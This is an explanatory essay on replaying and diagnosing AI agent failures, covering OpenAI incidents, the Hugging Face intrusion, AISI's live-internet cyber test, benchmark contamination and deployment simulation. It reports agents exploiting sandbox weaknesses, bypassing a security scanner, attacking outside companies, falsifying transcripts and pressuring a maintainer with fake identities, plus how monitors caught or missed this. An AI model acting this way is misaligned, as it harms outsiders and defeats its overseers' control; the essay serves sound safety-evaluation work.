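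A repair can succeed without showing where the problem began. If an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a diagnoser can fix the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment. Canale and Soulis count both repairs as right, which makes sense if the goal is to complete the task, but the repair at step 5 is more informative for preventing the same mistake in future tasks.

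A model that can explain a failure may not be as good at preventing one. Canale and Soulis also had models watch recorded runs step by step, without knowing the outcome, and let them intervene at most once before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when diagnosing failed runs afterwards, but 30.6 when watching the same runs this way. Three other models showed no clear difference.

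### Whether reading the transcript is enough

Reading a transcript takes much less compute than replaying a run. In a small experiment in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) needed one model call per failure to diagnose it from the log, 10 to find the repairs with their replay method, and 21 to try every candidate repair. Reading also has no side effects and works when nobody can restore the environment, which is often the case with failures outside a test. Even evaluators who use replays usually have to read the transcript first to decide where to start the replay.

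The results from *ReplayRCA* partly support this approach, because the models diagnosed failures by reading transcripts, and the replays only tested whether the diagnoses worked. The best models repaired about half of a set of stubborn failures, so transcripts do contain useful information about what went wrong. But an engineer can't reliably tell whether a proposed correction works without replaying it.

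Checking a diagnosis against the opinions of other people or models can only partly substitute for replaying the run. In *ReplayRCA*, models scored an average of 48.1 points when they picked the step that the others chose most often, and 30.5 when they picked a different step. But GPT-6 Astra, which picked the most popular step more often than any other model, came eighth in actual repairs.

A method can also match the labels by using a shortcut. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always blaming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on some existing benchmarks. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

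Some failures can be fixed only by making two changes at once. Li and colleagues planted errors in the messages between four agents, and in eight of the 24 cases two wrong messages both had to be corrected. Neither diagnosis from the log nor replays that changed one message at a time found any of these pairs, so the single replacement in *ReplayRCA* would miss them too. The test used simple arithmetic and agents based on a very small model, so it is weak evidence about how well current leading models can read logs.

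Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a cheaper method than replaying every failure if its users had checked it against replays on a representative sample and reported how often it was wrong. For example, a team with 1,000 failed runs could have a model diagnose all of them, then replay 100 chosen at random, with and without the proposed corrections. If the corrections raised the success rate by 45 percentage points on average, the team would know roughly how much to trust the other 900 diagnoses.

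This is probably the best compromise for most teams, but it works only if the 100 runs are typical. Runs that stayed within files and databases the team controls are the easiest to replay. If the team leaves out runs that involved customers or other companies' servers because it can't restore their original conditions, it will have no evidence about how well the diagnoses work for those failures, which may be the most serious.

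## Re-running real incidents: two cases at OpenAI in 2026

Failures that reach real users and other companies are usually the hardest to reproduce, because nobody recorded the original situation for that purpose. OpenAI dealt with two such incidents in mid-2026. In the first, an experimental model took unwanted actions during internal use, and OpenAI later re-ran it in some of the same situations with new safeguards. In the second, hundreds of agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

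### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a general-purpose model that can work on a task by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved an Erdős conjecture about unit distances, and OpenAI made it available internally for limited, monitored use.

Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when their sandbox (the isolated computer they work in) blocked them. This model often kept trying. In one internal test, it entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing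 its results. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and got around a security scanner that blocked it. It said it was doing this in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. Many of its safeguards also checked one action at a time, but a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new evaluations based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user reviews it.

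To turn a failure into an evaluation, researchers have to decide which of its conditions matter. For the contest, they might keep the two conflicting instructions and the sandbox that blocks one of them, but change the task and replace GitHub with a copy. If the new test is too close to the original, the model can pass by learning to avoid one specific mistake, and if it is too different, it may no longer provoke the failure. OpenAI says an evaluation should resemble real use in its tasks and run length. It also says better results on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures.

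She could not fully restore the original contest anyway. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, so a model entering the contest today can read about the method its predecessor had to invent.

### Replaying the failures with new safeguards

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

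OpenAI warns in a footnote that the model may not repeat the misaligned action in every replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the environment is imperfectly reconstructed. If the model behaves well in a replay, the monitor has nothing to catch, so to interpret the result, a reader needs to know how often the misbehaviour recurred and how much of it the monitor caught. OpenAI gives no rates of any kind, including for false alarms. It also doesn't mention any check by outsiders or describe a control, such as replays of the same environments with the old safeguards.

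Even a perfect result on a small set would be weak evidence, as the coding agent's 20 clean runs were. A monitor that misses one in five misaligned actions would still have about a 7% chance of catching every action in a set of 12.

OpenAI's examples of low-severity misses also show how much severity can depend on luck. In one, many of the model's processes were stuck, and it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out and never ran. If it had run in another replay, the consequences could have been worse, although the model's decision and the monitor's mistake would have been the same. Judging severity by what an action could have done would be safer.

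The replays were also limited to failures that somebody had noticed. They are reasonable evidence that the new safeguards would help with those failures, but weak evidence about how many other failures the model might produce.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

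According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were supposed to work in isolation. But about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July when the company locked them out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

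OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the right flag, which they had worked out from public information instead of by exploiting the software. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so these agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

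METR's report describes several conditions that came together:

| Condition in July | Could a sealed copy restore it? |
|---|---|
| Tasks that were impossible by accident | Yes, by using the same tasks |
| Tens of thousands of agents running in parallel, some for several days | Yes, but at great expense |
| A package store that all the agents shared | Yes, with the old software and a record of the store's contents |
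| A highly persistent internal model | Only by OpenAI, which has locked the model away |
| An outside target that the agents could reach | Only as an imitation |

The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a lot. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from this group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This doesn't prove that the impossible tasks caused the attack, but a re-run without them would be a poor test of whether the attack could happen again.

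The internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company stopped all use of the internal model on 25 July and moved its weights to restricted storage. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it prevents outsiders from checking what the model would do under other conditions.

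The outside target is even harder to restore. An evaluator could build an imitation of Hugging Face with the same weaknesses, but the agents had also searched the public internet, where they found working credentials that other people had exposed. If she let them search it again, they could now find reports of the incident. If she gave them an imitation of the internet as well, they might notice and behave differently. (The next case deals with the harm that tests on live systems can do.)

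Even a perfect copy might turn out differently. One agent started the main message board by asking for help with an impossible task, and another found the credentials. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment for reasons METR couldn't determine. The 700 attackers also influenced one another, so they are closer to one observation of a group than to 700 observations of individual agents. To estimate how often such a group would attack an outside company, an evaluator would need to run many separate groups.

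### An accidental rerun

OpenAI had already unintentionally repeated part of the incident. Agents had been using an earlier message board in the same package store since May. After their activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI switched to a fresh installation without the old messages, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and restarted its experiments on 7 July.

By the following afternoon, some agents were communicating through the store again. Later that day, according to METR, an agent that didn't know about this new board created another, which became the main board for the attack. So the behaviour came back at least twice after OpenAI removed the old messages and changed the store's security.

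This is better evidence than a single incident that the behaviour wasn't due to chance, but the new boards weren't independent of the old one. OpenAI says that the internal model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and that its training had reinforced unauthorised communication in rare cases. A model without that history might have behaved differently in the same environment.

On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the store.

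### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis and could remove non-public information from the report.

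The evidence improved greatly over the three visits. By the second, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When OpenAI traced a sample of messages about the attack, only about a quarter came from agents in this set. OpenAI provided a much broader set for the third visit. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors in the transcripts. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely or certain author for six more. METR concludes that its final set covers well over 95% of the agents' activity on the board, or a little over 90% after accounting for gaps within individual transcripts.

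The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. They left most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading account of the other agents. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

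In what METR calls "experiments", it traced messages, estimated when actions took place, and used Sol to search the transcripts for certain kinds of behaviour, but it never re-ran the agents. It couldn't query the internal model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things under other circumstances. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what happened, but not of how likely it was or which change would have prevented it.

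### Old logs and new actions

An evaluator can test a new safeguard on an old incident by running the recorded logs through the safeguard or by letting a model act again with it in place, and OpenAI did both.

OpenAI tested its auto-review system on logs of runs from the incident. In this system, a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. In these preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

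Such a test is safe, takes few resources, and uses the agents' actual actions. But it can't measure how the agents would have reacted to the safeguard. If the reviewer had blocked an agent's first dangerous action, the agent might have stopped, or it might have looked for another route, as the long-running model did when the scanner blocked it. A reviewer that flags 90% of the dangerous actions in a log could therefore prevent nearly all of the harm or much less than 90% of it.

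OpenAI also says that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This offers limited reassurance because hacking was the assigned task, and a filter that flags the whole test doesn't separate unrequested hacking from the work OpenAI had assigned.

According to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), OpenAI says that its usual safeguards, such as monitoring of the models' reasoning, would probably have let it intervene sooner. An evaluator could help test this claim by feeding the logs to the monitor in order and checking when it would first have raised an alarm. METR estimated the time of each action, usually to within a minute. About 65 hours passed between the first message on the main board and the moment when an agent first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, so even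 a slow alarm could have come in time.

She would also have to count false alarms on ordinary runs and use a version of the monitor that nobody had adjusted after the incident. OpenAI improved the monitors for its review of past runs after learning what to look for, so their results show what it can find now rather than what it would have found in July.

An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The news site CyberScoop reports that under OpenAI's new rules, staff will get an alert within 30 minutes and unresolved problems will automatically pause the work. The automatic pause addresses the failure of 27 June more directly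 than a better detector would. Testing whether it works in practice would require a drill, since old logs can't show how staff will respond.

OpenAI did let models act again in a new evaluation, which measures how often they compromise systems outside the task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this tendency could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the models used the harness and system prompt from its products. (It names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another.)

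This is more direct evidence about behaviour than the test on old logs, because the models could respond to the new conditions. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents run at once. If the rate falls from 1% of runs to 0.01%, there is still an 86% chance that at least one agent in 20,000 independent runs will do it. In July, one agent's request for help was enough to start the main board, and over 90% of the 533 agents already established there joined the attack soon after it began. A safeguard that works well on single agents therefore also needs to be tested on groups.

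### Testing why the agents attacked

METR had Sol label the reasons 100 agents expressed for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Sol labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' trajectories. It judged the scorer to be the main reason for about 60% and solutions or trajectories for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions.

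An agent's stated reason for acting may not be why it acted, but an evaluator can test an explanation by changing one circumstance, as with failed runs. For example, she could run 20 sealed copies of the test, each with a scorer that checks how agents got their flags, and give the agents in ten of them the scorer's complete source code. Those agents would no longer need to break into anything to learn how the scorer works, but they would still have a reason to look for solutions.

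Suppose the agents attack the imitation of Hugging Face in eight of the ten copies without the source code and in two of the ten with it. If the code made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so this result would support METR's explanation. If the agents attacked equally often in both groups, the search for solutions would look more important. She has to count copies rather than agents because agents on the same board aren't independent.

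OpenAI's test of its product harness was a less clean comparison because it changed the harness and the system prompt together. The result suggests that the combination helps, but OpenAI would also have to test each change separately to find out which part is responsible.

OpenAI gave the agents different amounts of reasoning on the same benchmark, and those given more were more likely to use the message board. Longer reasoning may make a model more willing to break rules, or it may just give the agent more time to come across the board. An evaluator could separate these explanations by telling every agent about the board at the start and comparing how many use it at each level of reasoning.

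She could also give agents a way to report that a task is impossible. If this stopped most of them from looking for ways to cheat, the case that the accidentally impossible tasks caused this behavior would be much stronger, and the reporting option might be an easy remedy.

### Access and records

Even perfect reruns would not show how the model acquired its tendencies. METR had called for broader investigations before it examined the Hugging Face incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants AI companies to log serious incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigations of the worst ones. These researchers should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. METR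 also suggests ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

At OpenAI, METR had access to the transcripts and interviews but not the model, and the agreed scope excluded training. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also sees a use for narrower ones that establish the basic facts quickly. There are many incidents to investigate. The Decoder reports that by May 2026, METR had used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

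Any later investigation depends on what the company has kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published in August 2025, asks for logs of the agents' activity, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agents used.

OpenAI kept much of this, but the gaps would matter for a replay. METR's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to infer the timing of individual actions from clues such as an agent checking the clock. Some transcripts broke off early, and others lost sections when the agents' containers (the isolated environments they ran in) reset. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, a week after the attack. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the package store. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.

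A replay from the evening of 10 July, just before the attack, would need the store's contents at that moment. A complete copy from ten days later would also contain everything the agents had added since then, including their instructions for the attack.

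## Tests that can be run only once

Some AI evaluations are one-shot tests, which nobody can repeat under the same conditions. Evaluators can copy a model's weights exactly, and a test seldom damages the model, but running the test may harm people outside it, use up its questions, or change the people who take part.

### How engineers test devices that work once

Engineers can test most products repeatedly and count the failures, as Balakrishnan (2017) points out in *Robust Estimators and Test-Statistics for One-Shot Device Testing Under the Exponential Distribution*. A one-shot device, however, works only once. González, Jaenada and Pardo (2025) give airbags, missiles and fire extinguishers as examples in *Robust statistical inference for accelerated life-tests with one-shot devices under log-logistic distributions*. Engineers use up a sample of the devices and judge the rest by the results.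 Each test shows only whether the device still worked at that moment. If an extinguisher fails after five years in storage, the engineer can't tell when in those years it broke down.

These devices are usually very reliable, so tests under normal conditions produce few failures to learn from. Engineers therefore raise the stress, for example with heat or humidity, and calculate back to normal conditions. This requires a formula that links stress to lifetime. González and colleagues assume that the probability of a device failing by time *t* is

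F(t) = t^β / (t^β + α^β)

where α is the median lifetime and β controls the shape of the curve. They also assume that the logarithm of each of these two numbers changes in a straight line with the stress.

Suppose β is always 2, and the median lifetime is 10 months at 80°C and 20 months at 60°C. The median doubles with every 20 degrees of cooling, so it should be 80 months at 20°C. After a year, about 59% of the devices at 80°C and 26% of those at 60°C will have failed, and the formula predicts about 2% at 20°C. Testing 100 devices at 20°C would produce only about two failures, too few for a precise estimate. But the prediction is wrong if the straight line doesn't continue down to 20°C.

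An AI evaluator can test an unlimited number of identical copies of a model, an advantage no engineer has. But her test often uses up something outside the model that she may not be able to replace. She also has no formula for predicting how the model will behave in ordinary use from how it behaves in a stressful test.

### Agents on the live internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing a new network with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, these agents were allowed to use the open internet, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

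Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

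AISI can't responsibly repeat this test in the same form. In July it didn't expect the agents to target real people, but if it ran the test again, it would be knowingly exposing people to that risk. A repeat also wouldn't restore the original conditions. The people the agents contacted now know about the attempts. Much of the activity took place on GitHub, and AISI and GitHub have since removed what the agents left behind. Future models may also have been trained on accounts of the incident.

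Even the 122 runs weren't independent repeats. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but this is a poor estimate of how often a fresh run would include such actions, because they came mainly from one sustained line of activity. AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents that had the necessary instructions also took unsanctioned actions.

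Open internet access, disabled filters and a seemingly impossible task bring out failures that might be rare in normal use, much as heat does in an engineer's test. But nobody knows how to calculate from these runs how often the failures would occur in normal use, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" with the filters off and no restrictions on the network, while AISI says it didn't anticipate their extent and severity. There was no comparison group with the filters on or the network restricted, so the runs can't show how surprising the attacks were. They do show that the behaviour is possible, which takes only one well-documented run.

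### Sealed copies and read-only access

An evaluator could repeat such a test without harming outsiders by building a sealed simulation of the outside world, with an imitation of GitHub, invented software projects and a model playing each maintainer. She could reset everything after each run, so that no agent would find what another had left behind. With 100 separate runs, she could estimate how often an agent attacks under these conditions, which she can't do from AISI's runs.

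A test with a simulated maintainer would lose the reactions of real people. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A simulated maintainer who gave in immediately, or never replied, would have led to a different run. The results would depend partly on the model that plays the maintainer.

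Read-only access preserves more of the real internet. The agent can read pages and download tools, but it can't post messages, create accounts or upload files. The evaluator can record each blocked attempt, but won't learn what the agent would have done next if the attempt had succeeded. The protection is imperfect because a request for a web page can carry data out in the address, and some sites perform an action when they receive a request. The live internet also keeps changing, so two agents run a month apart won't read the same pages.

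Either restriction could also make the agent suspect a test. AISI doesn't know how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, even though they were on the real internet. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how three Anthropic models reacted when a misconfigured test let them attack real organisations. Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, but then decided it was in a simulation. An internal prototype concluded that its target was real and stopped. In an unconvincing copy, all three might attack, and the evaluator couldn't identify the one that stops when the target is real.

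AISI plans to use finer network controls and monitoring that can flag or block an action during the run. It will also require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. These measures could preserve more realism than a sealed copy, but the safety of people outside the test would then depend on the monitor detecting a harmful action in time. In July, AISI had only general security monitoring, which raised the alarm on the 28th, three days after the behaviour began.

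Searching records of past tests is safer than repeating a test because it exposes nobody to new risks, and it can cover far more runs. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour. Such a search can show whether something similar happened before, but not how often Mythos 5 would do it again.

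### Questions that models have already seen

Anyone can rerun SWE-bench Verified repeatedly without harming anyone. A model receives a description of a software problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. Hidden tests then check whether the model's solution works without breaking anything else. The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on it.

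One reason was that models had seen some of the answers. Programmers had published their fixes before anyone turned the fixes into a test, and many AI developers train models on public code. To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

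This method can show that a problem has leaked, but not that it hasn't. A model that can't reproduce a fix may still have retained enough from training to find it more easily. OpenAI also doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had seen in training, so nobody can correct the scores by leaving those problems out.

The other reason was faulty scoring. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. For example, some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions.

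That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it can score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. The leaks make this worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass even an unreasonable test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considers almost impossible, which are worth about 6 percentage points. In one, it correctly recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description didn't clearly specify.

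A new model's score on SWE-bench Verified is repeatable in principle but hard to interpret, because some hidden tests score solutions incorrectly and the model may have trained on the published fixes. Correcting the tests would remove the scoring errors, but developers can't easily remove what a model learned in training. An evaluator could reproduce the original conditions only with a model whose training data ended before programmers published the fixes.

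### Secret tests and fresh ones

Keeping the questions secret prevents most leaks. OpenAI recommends putting benchmarks behind passwords and adding canary strings, which are unique text that helps developers find and remove a test from their training data. It also wants experts to write more tests privately, so that the answers are never public.

But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. OpenAI's engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by reading the problems and their tests, which critics of a secret benchmark can't do. A secret test also doesn't stay entirely secret, because an evaluator testing a hosted model has to send the questions to the developer's servers and rely on the developer not to train on them.

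She can instead write a fresh version of the test for each new generation of models. The difficulty is comparing scores, since the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. An old model can help if its training ended before the original questions appeared. Suppose she gets these results:

| Model | Original test | Fresh test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the original test appeared | 50% | 45% | 5 |
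| Trained afterwards | 75% | 60% | 15 |

The first model hadn't seen either version, so its drop suggests that the fresh test is 5 points harder. The second model's score fell by 15 points, and the extra 10 are a rough estimate of how much the leaks had helped it. This assumes that the added difficulty affects both models equally, which may be wrong when one is much stronger than the other. She also needs access to the old model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

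### Learning from the scores alone

A test can become less reliable with repeated use even if nobody leaks the questions. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a model on a test whose questions the developer never sees, keeps the changes that raise the score, and drops the others. Some of the changes kept will have helped only by luck on those particular questions, so the final score will be too high.

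Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much accuracy can be overstated when an analyst reuses a holdout, the data kept back to check a result. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half of the examples as training data and half as the holdout. The simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined them into a predictor. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on the holdout but did no better than chance on fresh data.

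Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can ask about the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of examples a model gets right. For each query, Thresholdout

1. calculates the average on the training data and on the holdout
2. compares the difference with a threshold, to which it has added random noise
3. returns the training average if the difference is below the threshold
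4. otherwise returns the holdout average with some more noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget

It stops answering when the budget runs out.

A benchmark with a public half and a secret half could work this way, with the public half treated as the training data. Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. If a model scores 80% on the public half and 79% on the secret half, the developer would probably get the answer 80%, and learn only that the two scores are close. If the model instead scores 65% on the secret half, the answer would be something like 65.4%, and the budget would shrink by one. The noise keeps any single question from influencing the answers much, so the developer can't gradually tune a model to the secret questions.

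The guarantee covers the whole series of queries, even if each query depends on the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer that Thresholdout gives before the budget runs out is within τ of the true average, meaning the average over the whole population from which the holdout is a random sample. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the formula for device lifetimes.) For *m* queries and a budget of *B*, the holdout needs a number of examples on the order of

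(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The first factor is roughly the amount of data *m* queries would need if the analyst chose them all in advance. The second is the increase needed to let her choose queries based on earlier answers. Because *m* appears only inside logarithms, she can make a huge number of queries as long as few of them count against the budget.

But the formula leaves out some large constants. With the constants from the proof, answering 1,000 queries to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, with a budget of 10, would require a holdout of about 17 million examples, while SWE-bench Verified has 500. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof aren't intended for direct use. In their experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result with a holdout of 10,000 examples and much less noise than the proof requires. So the method can work with a far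 smaller holdout, but without the formal guarantee.

Thresholdout also wouldn't have protected SWE-bench Verified, because it limits what developers can learn from scores, and the models had learned from the published fixes. Its guarantee applies only if the holdout is a random sample of the tasks that matter, but the benchmark's 500 problems came from 12 projects and went through a long selection process.

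### Participants who learn

People also remember the tests they take. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to both language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants could read online forums but not post on them.

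From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that represent steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone with a fully equipped laboratory, and were given only safety training and the goal of each task. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). This was the trial's main outcome. It is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 40.4% of people with models and 18.8% of those without to succeed. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

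Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models may have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it, though the analysis gives an 85.5% probability that they helped. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

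The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial can't repeat it, because they now have up to 156 hours of laboratory experience and would no longer qualify as beginners. For the same reason, the trial couldn't have each person do the tasks once with a language model and once without. An AI model can be retested using a fresh copy that retains nothing from the previous test, but people carry over what they learned. A trial like this therefore needs separate groups, and differences between individuals add to the noise.

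New beginners could replace the original participants, but the models are also hard to restore. Participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the selection changed during the trial. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. OpenAI has since set a shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3, another model used in the trial. A new trial with a later model would measure how much that model helps, so it would not repeat the original test.

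Suppose a trial in 2027 finds that the latest models triple the success rate. The models may have improved, but the new participants may also have more practice with chatbots, and luck may have affected the result of either trial. A trial with three groups could separate some of these explanations. One group would have only the internet, another would also have a mid-2025 model, if its developer still had it, and the last would have a current model. Since all three groups would come from the same population at the same time, a general rise in people's experience with AI couldn't explain a difference between the two groups with models.

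For a decision about a current model, the comparison between that model and the internet alone matters most, and it doesn't require a 2025 model. But a new trial with the same main outcome would have to be much larger. It would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Measuring partial progress would take fewer people. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with language models completed 21 of them. The models may have helped people start and get further, even though few finished. A new trial could make partial progress its main outcome from the beginning, but that would be weaker evidence about the danger, because someone who completes most of the steps still hasn't produced a virus.

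## Forecasting a new model's failures by replaying real conversations

Releasing a new model shows how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, but only after the misbehaviour has reached users. In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to estimate these rates before release, which it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. This is resampling with a different model, and it aims to match the rate of a behaviour rather than any particular reply.

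In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Because the researchers work at OpenAI, they could compare the forecasts with what happened after each release.

### The five steps

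The method works as follows:

1. The evaluator picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. She keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
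4. The evaluator adds any new kinds to her list, freezes the instructions that a judge will use to detect each one, and counts. If the judge flags 30 of 100,000 replies as harassment, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.
5. After the release, the same judge labels a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the evaluator compares the results with her forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, and most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The judge was GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning.

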